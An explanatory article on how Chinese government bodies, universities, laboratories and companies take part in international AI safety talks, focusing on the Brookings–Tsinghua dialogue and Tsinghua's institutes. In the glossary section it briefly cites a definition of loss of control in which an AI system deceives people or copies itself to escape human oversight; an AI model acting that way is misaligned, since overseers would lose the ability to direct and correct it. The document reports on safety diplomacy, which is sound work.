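# China in international AI safety talks: government, universities and companies, and the role of Tsinghua University

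## The Chinese institutions involved and the kinds of talks they join

Chinese officials, scholars, state-backed laboratories and companies have taken part in international work on AI safety since the late 2010s. AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, such as someone using a model to attack a power grid, or a system that people can no longer correct or switch off. China and the United States build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so foreign governments and scientists have good reason to want Chinese participants. Finding the right ones is difficult because they come from several very different groups, some of which represent China while others are only based there.

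Three events in 2026 show the range of Chinese institutions involved and the talks they join. In London, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the computer scientist Zhang Ya-Qin, both professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, signed a declaration with Western colleagues on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to the university's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). On 16 July, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed a treaty in Shanghai founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

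The professors, Wang and He Lifeng each did work that the others could not have done. The professors committed only themselves, while Wang signed for the Chinese government. He Lifeng was in New York for trade talks, and the official account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, at the end. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported that Bessent called the meeting "very successful".

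### Who does what in the Chinese state

The fullest public account of the bureaucracy is *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* by Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy. Sheehan cautions that turf wars in Beijing are hard for outsiders to see and that parts of his account are informed speculation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* matches his account on most points. The rough outline below draws on both. "The 2024 talks" refers to the first US–China government meeting on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024.

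| Body | Part in talks abroad | Power over AI models | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Leads AI diplomacy; led the 2024 talks | None at home | Few; relies on outside experts |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Sent a vice-minister to the 2023 UK summit; joined the 2024 talks | Mostly indirect since a 2023 reorganisation | Expert committees; funds research |
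| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Joined the 2024 talks | Co-signs the regulator's rules; guides industry standards | Yes, notably at CAICT, its think tank and testing body |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Joined the 2024 talks; little practice with foreign officials | Writes binding rules and clears services before release | Yes, through the standards committee TC260 and the cybersecurity centre CNCERT |
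| Ministry of Commerce | Works on trade talks, which took in AI in 2026 | Export controls | Not a model-testing body |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Joined the 2024 talks; more visible in 2026 | Coordinates policy and co-signs rules | Mainly planners |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Seldom visible | Enforce network security; help test for cyber weaknesses | Yes, in cybersecurity |
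| Communist Party commissions | The foreign affairs commission joined the 2024 talks | Direct and approve policy | Draw on the ministries and agencies below them |

The foreign ministry usually negotiates for China. Its Department of Arms Control now coordinates AI work across the ministry, and the department's head is titled coordinator for AI affairs. But in the 2024 talks with the United States, the ministry's North American and Oceanian department led the delegation, supported by the science and industry ministries, the planning commission and the cyberspace regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* takes this choice as a sign that Beijing saw the talks chiefly as a way to steady relations with Washington, much as it had used climate talks. The American delegation, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, came to manage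 a technology risk.

Whichever department leads, the foreign ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct the bodies that manage AI at home, in Asia Society's assessment. It can agree on a principle with a foreign government, but other agencies would have to carry out any commitment that affected Chinese models. The commerce ministry has real power through export controls, though the planning commission can intervene in cases involving strategic technology. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that a commerce ministry spokesman announced the September 2026 exchange as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. He Lifeng, who led the Chinese side, has more influence than either ministry. He sits on the Politburo, which is made up of the Party's top two dozen or so officials, and once ran the planning commission.

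The Cyberspace Administration holds most of the power over AI models themselves. Developers must register generative AI services with it and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. For most of the past five years, it tested for politically unwelcome output, a concern it calls "content security". Over roughly the last two years, it has broadened its focus to include AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of AI agents. Bodies under it have also written about loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

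Foreign analysts disagree about how to deal with this regulator. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes (national bodies that test advanced models), concluded that the regulator's central role in censorship made it an undesirable partner. The survey also judged that the regulator would probably make the decision if China ever blocked a model on safety grounds. Sheehan puts more weight on that power. He considers the regulator the best counterpart for talks on mandatory testing, perhaps as head of a working group, but would not have it lead a delegation.

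Most of the people who can test a model work a level or two below the ministries, in places such as CAICT, or outside government. Their access is also limited. Asia Society finds nothing in China like the close working arrangements between US government testers and American developers. It also finds no sign that China's technical institutes have the links to security agencies that they would need to test models under classified conditions. The armed forces follow commercial AI through a separate channel.

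The Party sits above all of these institutions. Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, chairs the commission that oversees cyberspace policy, and the Cyberspace Administration also serves as that commission's office. Ding Xuexiang, who like Cai is a member of the Politburo's Standing Committee, chairs the equivalent commission for science, which has its office in the science ministry. Ministries draft the rules, but these commissions set the political direction, and their leaders seldom meet foreigners to talk about AI. As a result, according to Sheehan, the officials best placed to deal with Americans often hold little power, while powerful officials often lack both the experience and the desire to do so.

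Beijing has not given responsibility for AI to a single body, partly because AI affects growth, censorship, diplomacy, policing and war, which different bodies already handle. Asia Society adds a political reason: since the Party congress of 2022, Xi has balanced the portfolios of his senior colleagues and has not given any one of them the whole AI agenda. Government bodies also issue AI policies jointly. Eight signed the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) from MIIT, the industry ministry, and ten issued the AI ethics review measures of April 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

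The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning body, comes closest to a coordinator. The leadership gave it that job after ChatGPT showed how far China was behind the United States, but never announced the appointment. Sheehan could not establish how the coordination works or whether it works well. The commission's international role has grown. In June 2026 Zhou Haibing, a deputy head of the commission, took a question on global AI governance at a news conference with the foreign minister, China Daily reported. A month later the commission released its own international cooperation plan.

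The US system is also fragmented. The government's main model-testing centre, CAISI, depends on voluntary agreements with developers and has no power to stop a release. A meeting between the two governments can therefore easily lack either people with authority or people with test results.

### Universities, laboratories, think tanks and companies

Many of the Chinese participants in international meetings come from outside the ministries. Their institutions vary widely in how independent they are of the state, but none is independent in the way that a private American university is. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites research finding that the Party has extensive control over university administration, staffing and research priorities.

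Universities, Tsinghua above all, are publicly funded, and their senior professors speak abroad with some freedom. In April 2026 Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, warned of existential risk from AI at a public meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill (Tsinghua University, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill*, 2026). A serving Chinese official would be unlikely to join that panel.

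State-backed laboratories also depend on government support, but they build models, so they bring engineers and test results. The Shanghai AI Lab runs a widely used evaluation platform, OpenCompass, and has published a benchmark that covers whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) has done more as a host, bringing foreign safety researchers to its annual conference. State backing can make a laboratory awkward to work with. In 2025, the United States added BAAI to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named on it. The director of a third laboratory, Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen, has spoken openly about severe AI accidents, but *Chinese AISI Counterparts* judged the lab less suitable as a partner for international work because of its close links to the Chinese military.

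Government think tanks are closer to policymakers and have less freedom to improvise. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, drafts technical material for it and tests commercial models. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a large state research academy, works on policy, and its scholars can press the government a little in public. One of them, Zhao Hai, called for reviving official AI talks with Washington at the Davos meeting in January 2026, four months before the two presidents agreed to do so.

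Few independent organisations take part. The most active abroad is Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that researches AI safety and brings Chinese and foreign experts together. It has no official standing and gets its access by working with bodies that do. It worked with CAICT to collect examples of good safety practice and with the Shanghai AI Lab to write a risk management framework. Concordia also publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China, which is one of the main English-language sources on the subject and covers events in which Concordia itself takes part.

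Private companies have the frontier models and the people who understand them best. Their money comes from customers and investors, but they need the regulator's clearance to launch a service, so they have reason to be cautious in public. They also have commercial reasons to do safety work, because a good score on CAICT's tests helps sell a product.

The term "non-official", which foreigners often use for everyone outside the ministries and the Party apparatus, can mislead because some of these people have close ties to the government. Fu Ying, a frequent speaker on AI risk who is associated with two Tsinghua institutes, is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. Xue Lan chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes him as an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Neither can commit the government to anything,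 but both have access to it, and the foreign ministry relies on their institute for ideas.

That closeness is the main reason to talk to such people, since an argument made to Xue in London or Washington may reach officials in Beijing. It also means that a foreign counterpart can rarely tell a personal view from one that officials have already approved. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published by the newsletter AI Safety in China, gathered four expert commentaries from around the presidential summit of May 2026 and noted that such views are not official policy but help to shape the domestic debate. The four differ over what to negotiate. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua wanted narrow technical exchanges and thought a sweeping framework unrealistic, while Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai insisted that China would not accept rules that Washington had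 defined alone. In the newsletter's summaries, none of the four criticises Beijing's conduct.

### Three tracks and five levels of commitment

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, such as those in Geneva in 2024 and New York in 2026. Track 2 talks involve only non-officials. Examples are the long-running AI dialogue between Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which produced the London declaration. In Track 1.5 talks, officials attend in a private capacity alongside experts, so the officials can try out ideas without having to defend them as policy.

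Meetings do not always fit these three categories. The first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, was Track 1 by status, but DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes China's delegation as academics led by a vice-minister. The Capitol Hill meeting does not fit comfortably in any category, since a sitting senator chaired it and an adviser to China's cabinet was among the speakers.

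The track shows who took part. How far they committed themselves is a separate matter, which can be ranked on five levels.

Attending a meeting involves the least commitment. When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions, although China was not a member. Signing a statement involves more, because the signatory endorses a description of the problem and perhaps a general aim, as the Chinese government did with the Bletchley Declaration. A pledge goes further, because the signatory promises to do something itself. Zhipu AI, a Chinese model developer, made a pledge at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and AI Safety in China reported that 17 Chinese companies later endorsed a domestic set of safety commitments.

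Submitting to a test is a bigger commitment than making a promise, because someone else can check whether the promise is kept. CAICT invites companies to register for its safety assessments, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the latest round. The Cyberspace Administration's checks before release, by contrast, are compulsory. These tests are designed for China's own purposes, so passing one proves little to a foreign government unless that government can see the method and the results. The biggest commitment is joining a treaty, which creates legal obligations between states.

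A signatory can stop at any level of commitment, and a country can take part at several levels at once. Chinese representatives attended the Seoul summit and a Chinese company made a pledge there, but China was not among the governments that agreed to build a network of safety institutes. More binding texts are not necessarily more concerned with safety. The London declaration names specific dangers and calls for stronger safeguards on frontier models, though it binds no government. The Shanghai treaty is binding on its members, but it sets up an organisation for AI cooperation in general.

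### Safety, security and development

Where these texts have a Chinese version, it relies on the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". Chinese speakers use it for the safety of an AI system, and it is also the second half of the standard terms for national security and cybersecurity.

China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to add an article on AI. Under the new Article 20, the state is to improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and what AI Safety in China translates as "safety/security oversight". The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety, which would have officials check whether a model might deceive its operators or help someone make a pathogen, or security, which would have them check whether AI threatens networks, data or the state's control of information. The wording lets officials act on either meaning, though the mention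 of ethics favours safety and the article's place in a chapter on promoting cybersecurity favours security.

An older Party phrase, that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", can be misread in a similar way. Sheehan, whom *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites, found that the Party had historically used it mainly to refer to national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. Readers who know the debate on loss of control may instead take "controllable" to mean that humans can keep control of AI systems. The list of risks that accompanies the word is usually the best guide to its meaning. TC260's 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework, for example, lists biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control, which clearly overlap with foreign ideas of AI safety.

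*Anquan* also tends to be paired with development. Balancing "development and security" is one of Xi's core messages, so Chinese institutions working on AI safety commonly have a mandate to promote AI as well. The network that China presented in early 2025 as its counterpart to foreign safety institutes has "Safety and Development" in its English name; DigiChina points out that the Chinese name puts development first. Foreign negotiators who want to talk only about catastrophic risk can expect to hear about access to computing power and training for poorer countries in the same meeting. LexisNexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) summarises the planning commission's cooperation plan of July 2026. Safety governance is one of the plan's eight initiatives, which also cover data supply, computing power and open-source software.

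## 2017 to 2022: First principles and US–China expert meetings

China's national AI strategy, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, was mainly a plan for economic growth, and safety was a small part of it. The State Council issued it on 20 July 2017. It aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Most of the text, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), is about research, industry, infrastructure and training. One passage is about using AI in military command.

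China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan predicted growth from AI but also disruption to employment, violations of privacy, and strains on law and international norms. It required China to keep AI development "safe, reliable, and controllable". It called for ethical norms in some areas by 2020, the first AI laws and a capacity to assess and control AI security by 2025, and a fuller legal and ethical system by 2030. The 2025 target matters most for China's later work abroad, because a country that cannot test models can contribute little to talks about testing.

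The State Council promised that China would "actively participate in global governance of AI" and study problems that all countries share. Its two examples were safety supervision and "robot alienation", an undefined phrase that seems to mean machines ceasing to serve human purposes. Other parts of the plan have a commercial motive. The government would encourage Chinese companies to lead the writing of international standards, partly to help sell Chinese AI overseas. It would also promote new international AI organisations as part of the Belt and Road, China's programme of investment abroad. WAICO, founded nine years later, fits this aim.

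### Two sets of principles in 2019

The plan did not set out the ethical norms itself. Two groups with overlapping membership did so in 2019, publishing their principles within a month of each other. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles and sat on the committee that wrote the national governance principles. Xue Lan of Tsinghua chaired that committee, and Tsinghua endorsed the Beijing AI Principles.

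BAAI, a state-backed laboratory, released the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019. Tsinghua, Peking University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences endorsed them. An industry alliance also endorsed them, and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent took part through it, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019).

The science ministry had set up Xue's committee in March, and New America's *Translation* (2019) lists its seven members. Five came from universities and the Academy of Sciences, one from the online retailer JD.com and one from Megvii, a computer vision company. Part of the committee's job was to find areas for international cooperation. It published eight principles on 17 June.

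The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* are more explicit about long-term risk than the text by Xue's committee. The last Beijing principle encourages continuous research on the potential risks of superintelligence and of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities. Zeng and his colleagues wrote this more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. Xue's committee wanted researchers to anticipate "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", but mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence.

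Both texts favour international cooperation. The Beijing AI Principles call for it to "avoid malicious AI race", while the committee's principles seek a broad consensus on international frameworks, standards and norms, "with full respect for each country's principles and practices". That reservation, which the Beijing AI Principles lack, lets every government keep its own way of governing AI, and Chinese diplomats would hardly have accepted a text without it.

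Neither text was binding. The Beijing principles relied on voluntary compliance by the institutions that endorsed them. The committee's principles had a ministry's backing but included no penalties or inspector. *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, records them as a central government document but calls them "aspirational". The two texts were useful to foreigners as a guide to what the science ministry's advisers thought, and as evidence that Chinese scientists were discussing superintelligence in public with the support of leading institutions.

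### Baidu joins a Western-led body and leaves

By then Baidu, China's largest search company, had joined the Partnership on AI, a US-led consortium of companies, research groups and charities whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. The Partnership announced on 16 October 2018 that Baidu was its first Chinese member (Partnership on AI, 2018). Membership brought Baidu's AI leaders into the Partnership's working groups, one of which dealt with safety-critical AI. Zhang Ya-Qin, Baidu's president at the time, said in a statement for the Partnership that safety, fairness and transparency "should not be an afterthought". He would sign the London declaration as a Tsinghua professor in 2026.

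The Partnership expected to add more Chinese members but had added none by 2020, when Baidu left. Baidu gave a financial reason and, in a statement quoted by IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, said it was discussing renewing its membership. Wired estimated the fee for a company at a few hundred thousand dollars, and Baidu's revenue in 2019 was $15.4 billion, so cost alone is a weak explanation. Outside experts thought that worsening relations between Washington and Beijing had more to do with it, but no public evidence settles the question. Baidu could leave without breaking any promise, and its departure left a leading Western forum on AI ethics without a Chinese company.

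### UNESCO and China's position papers

The Chinese government was more comfortable in the United Nations system, where states negotiate as equals. In 2020 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, appointed 24 experts to draft a global recommendation on the ethics of AI. Zeng Yi was one of them, serving independently of his government. He later represented China in the negotiations between governments over the text, according to *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2022), published by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which he directs.

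UNESCO's member states, including China, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 23 November 2021. The negotiations included 102 member states, with the United States, which had left UNESCO, among the observers (UNESCO 2021). The recommendation covers surveillance and social scoring (Computer Weekly, *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*), two practices for which foreign critics often attack China. Accepting it committed Beijing to little, because a UNESCO recommendation is not a treaty and each state decides how to apply it.

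In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN conference in Geneva on conventional weapons. In it, China urged states, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapons under human control. China submitted a second paper to the UN in November 2022, on the ethical governance of AI. Both papers set out what China wanted from everyone but gave little detail about how its own armed forces would use AI.

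### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

By then, American and Chinese specialists had been discussing military AI in private for two years. In July 2019 Tsinghua held a session on AI governance at its World Peace Forum, an annual security conference. Afterwards, people from Brookings approached Fu Ying, the former vice-minister, about a bilateral dialogue. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), described this approach in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a public event. Fu and John Allen, the retired American general who then headed Brookings, founded the dialogue, and the first round took place that October. The Minderoo Foundation of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest and the Berggruen Institute have funded the dialogue.

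Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, wanted it because he feared that each country would build up military AI in response to the other, with hardly any communication between them. He also thought that AI norms might begin between the two superpowers and spread to other countries, as he believed nuclear norms had.

The two teams have met about twice a year, online during the pandemic and otherwise mostly in third countries. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Colin Kahl, a former US under-secretary of defence, has led the American side in recent years. His team has included China specialists, war-game designers, a former head of AI testing in the air force and Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic. The Chinese team draws on a pool of nearly 30 people, mainly scholars of security, law and international relations. CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round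 XII* (2025) reported that Xue Lan briefed participants on China's AI sector over dinner at the Munich round in February 2025.

#### How a round works

For the first few years, the organisers published nothing so that participants could speak privately. Before the early rounds, the two sides exchanged memos. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If either side believes that the other does not understand these failures and will skip safeguards, it has a reason to skip them too. The memos gave each side written evidence that the other did understand.

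The tenth round, in Bali in June 2024, is the best documented. More than 30 people met for two days, according to CISS (2024). They compared their understanding of 23 terms, discussed AI companies in both countries, considered what the new talks between the two governments should cover, and planned the next phase of their own dialogue. They also split into groups for a simulated crisis run by Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

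Schneider's first scenarios were simple hypotheticals, meant to get people away from their prepared positions. They covered the accidental use of an AI-enabled conventional weapon, AI-made disinformation and, sooner than she had thought possible, AI and nuclear use. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. At in-person meetings, she put Americans and Chinese on the same team. The two delegations have also taken turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found their choices informative because they showed which dangers each delegation took most seriously.

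*Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) reports that other cases involved autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space or the deep ocean, and large models that advise commanders in battle. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai-based cybersecurity scholar who played in the games, thought afterward that AI would give commanders better information faster but could also create uncertainty that led to escalation.

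The subjects have since moved closer to what most people mean by AI safety. In Dubai in November 2025, participants worked through cases of non-state groups using AI and of AI systems behaving inconsistently (CISS, *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue*, 2025). In Munich in February 2026, participants discussed biological risks and how to keep humans from losing control of AI systems by aligning them, which means making them pursue the aims people intend (CISS, 2026).

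#### Two glossaries

The dialogue's main published product is a pair of glossaries, one by each team, though it is usually called a shared glossary. The teams modelled them on a glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022 after about ten years of work. Xiao and Zhu wrote of "consensus on 25 terms", but Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that, for at least the first six, the teams compared definitions published by their own governments' agencies and did not try to agree on a common wording.

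The Chinese and American teams defined "weapon" differently. The Chinese entry, in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), defines weapons by their purpose, such as killing enemy forces or destroying facilities, and divides them into offensive and defensive. The American entry, in Brookings (2024), takes its categories of ammunition and equipment from the Pentagon's dictionary. The teams also failed to agree on how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence, which any limit on autonomous weapons would require.

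In Munich in February 2025, the two sides exchanged 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American list defines a catastrophic risk as one that would do lasting harm to at least a fifth of a country's people, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Its definition of existential risk applies the same thresholds to the whole world. These thresholds are much lower than those of philosophers, who usually use the term to mean human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

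The Americans define loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it can deceive people or copy itself. The two teams worked on terms related to loss of control in Dubai in November 2025 and in Munich in February 2026.

Dong Ting, a CISS fellow in the terminology group, values the exercise because it reveals the reasons behind disagreements. One disagreement was about AGI. At the 2025 event, Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, observed that the Chinese participants had been more doubtful that it would come soon or at all. Dong attributed this to a Chinese view of intelligence as endless learning from experience, and to investors who want quick returns. Lu doubted that current methods would lead to AGI. Xiao warned against treating such doubts as the Chinese view, since scientists in China were arguing fiercely about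 the question. By June 2026, Lu was describing AGI as an issue of "paramount strategic importance" in the CISS collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

#### Results and influence on policy

By spring 2024 the teams reported agreeing that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human control, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Members of both delegations also contributed to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Xiao believes that the dialogue met its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding among the experts, though she concedes that political tension limited its progress. Schneider said that the United States had published and debated its policies on military AI, but that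 she was still waiting for comparable public statements from the Chinese side.

Participants also claim some influence on the two governments. Kahl said the talks had revealed a shared aim of keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that the teams were "proud" when Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in November 2024. Forrest went further and attributed the presidents' agreement to the glossary. That is hard to believe, because the first glossary came out less than three months before the presidents met, and the experts had announced their own agreement on the principle months earlier.

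Kahl's more modest suggestion is plausible but unproven. The order of events fits, and the idea could have reached officials through the dialogue, since both institutions invited official observers and sent summary reports to their governments, according to Xiao and Zhu. But in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Pentagon had already committed to keeping a human "in the loop", so Washington did not need to get the idea from the dialogue. If the talks changed any government's position, it was more likely Beijing's. Speaking at the same event, neither Kahl nor Xiao named a Chinese official who had taken up the idea or a Chinese document that included it.

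The dialogue also aimed to prepare the ground for official talks, but the early evidence that it succeeded is weak. The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, more than four years after the experts began their work. Hass later called that meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), saying the two delegations had arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome.

#### The objection that such talks commit nobody

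Hass has heard scepticism about Track 2 talks both while in government and since leaving it. Sceptics argue that scholars and former officials can agree on anything they like, since they have no weapons or models to restrain. In Geneva in the summer of 2026, Hass put this argument to David Edelman, an American participant and former official. Edelman accepted that the participants "are not the government" but saw this as an advantage, because they can explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". He added that serving officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies and depend on outsiders for ideas.

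That answers the charge that the talks are useless, but not the point about commitment. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, told an audience there in October 2026 that official talks matter because they bring "buy-in from Beijing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). By contrast, Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in a June 2024 commentary summarised by China-US Focus that talks led by non-governmental groups would do more for security than official ones, because the two governments wanted such different things from AI.

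A CISS fellow and a co-author complained in China-US Focus that most people in Track 2 talks on AI come from foreign policy and the military, and too few from science or industry. The Bali round supports their complaint, since the two main speakers in its session on AI companies were Sellitto of Anthropic and Lu, a think-tank scholar. Without engineers, the experts in these talks can define loss of control but will struggle to say how to test for it.

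The best argument for the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua is that it continued through a long gap in official talks. After the Geneva meeting of May 2024, the US and Chinese governments went more than two years without another official AI dialogue. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called this gap remarkable given the pace of the technology. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams met five times in that period.

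## How Tsinghua University became China's main academic participant

CISS, the Chinese partner in the Brookings dialogue, is one of several Tsinghua institutes that work with foreigners on AI. Tsinghua set up most of them between June 2018 and December 2020, including an institute for basic AI research, CISS itself, an institute for AI governance and an institute for joint work with industry. Qiu Yong, then the university's president, presented all of these except CISS as the "engines" of a single plan, according to Tsinghua AIR's *AIR Establishment and Contract Signing Ceremony Was Held* (2021). He wanted the governance institute to support China in "joining in or even leading" the international governance of AI.

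Tsinghua therefore planned for an international role several years before most governments took an interest in AI safety. It also had long-standing advantages. Xi Jinping and many other Chinese leaders studied there (The Star, *A 75-year-old Harvard grad is propelling China's AI ambitions*, 2022). Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) add in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the university has had an international outlook since its founding, which owed much to American education.

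### Andrew Yao's institute and college

Andrew Yao gives Tsinghua its scientific standing in these talks. Born in Shanghai, he earned doctorates in physics at Harvard and computer science at Illinois, then taught at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton, according to *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao, Doctor of Science honoris causa*, a tribute from MUST, a university in Macau. In 2000 he won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and he is still the only Chinese scientist to have won it. He left Princeton for a full-time post at Tsinghua in 2004. A year later he started an undergraduate programme, the Yao Class, whose graduates have gone on to some of China's leading AI start-ups and research institutions.

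Tsinghua formally established Yao's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) on 30 December 2010. Tsinghua reported that officials from the education ministry and the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds research, attended the inauguration in January 2011. The institute works on computer science, quantum information and AI. According to IIIS, by January 2024 it had trained more than 600 undergraduates and 167 PhDs, and more than 60 of its alumni were teaching at leading universities around the world. Yao had also recruited more than 30 senior researchers from overseas. Many foreign computer scientists therefore already know someone from IIIS when they meet Yao at AI safety talks.

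Yao also heads the College of AI, which Tsinghua established in April 2024 to train researchers and work on the foundations of AI. The college lists "AI safety theory" among its future research areas, along with large models and robotics, and ties all of this work to China's goal of self-reliance in science and technology. It reported that the Party secretary of Haidian, Tsinghua's home district in Beijing, took part in a signing ceremony for the college, so it has at least some local political support. The college's foreign contacts on safety include the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS and sent a delegation to the college for a joint seminar in March 2026.

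### Zhang Ya-Qin's industry institute

Zhang Ya-Qin founded the Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) on 1 December 2020. According to the World Economic Forum's *Ya-Qin Zhang*, he had spent 16 years at Microsoft, where he ran its Asian research laboratory and chaired its China business, and was then president of Baidu from 2014 to 2019. AIR does applied research with companies. At the opening ceremony, Zhang signed cooperation contracts with Baidu, the computer maker Lenovo, the software company AsiaInfo and BAAI, the state-backed laboratory.

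AIR recruited heavily from business. It said in its 2022 Chinese-language brochure that 78% of its core researchers had experience in industrial research and development, including former employees of Microsoft, Alibaba and Lenovo. Its foreign connections also come largely through Zhang's earlier career. Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, sent a video message to the opening, and AIR lists Turing Award winners from Berkeley and Cornell as members of one of its committees.

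### CISS and the governance institute

Tsinghua established CISS on 7 November 2018. The centre aims to advise policymakers on security and to improve foreigners' understanding of China's ideas and policies, according to its entry in On Think Tanks, a directory of policy institutes. AI is only one of its subjects. In October 2026, for example, its founding chair, Fu Ying, led a Chinese delegation to an Arctic conference in Iceland. Fu was ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and Britain, then a vice-minister, and later chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, according to her biography in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*.

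CISS often receives foreign visitors. Between 22 October and 19 November 2026, it hosted delegations from think tanks in the United States, Singapore and South Korea, from the European Union's security studies institute and from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, as well as a visitor from Germany's main foreign policy institute. CISS reported that several of these meetings covered AI and that the Nuclear Threat Initiative came to discuss how AI might affect biological risks. Foreign philanthropists have paid for CISS's best-known AI project, the Brookings dialogue.

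The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) works only on AI, and it studies policy rather than doing technical research. Tsinghua approved it in April 2020 and opened it that June under Xue Lan. Liang Zheng, a policy researcher, is a vice dean. I-AIIG lists the Technical University of Munich, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the International Telecommunication Union among its partners, and Tsinghua has since opened a hub with the United Nations University. Some of I-AIIG's research is on how to promote China's AI industry. In an interview that I-AIIG reproduces, Liang described AI in China as "an enabler to improve existing industry".

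I-AIIG's main event is an annual forum. The first, held in December 2020 with UNDP's support, brought together 70 guests and more than 200 online viewers, according to I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2020*. Speakers at later forums have included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing laureate who warns about catastrophic risks from AI, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. In 2025 I-AIIG held the forum in Melbourne. The subjects are broad, but the 2023 forum included a session on the safety of advanced AI.

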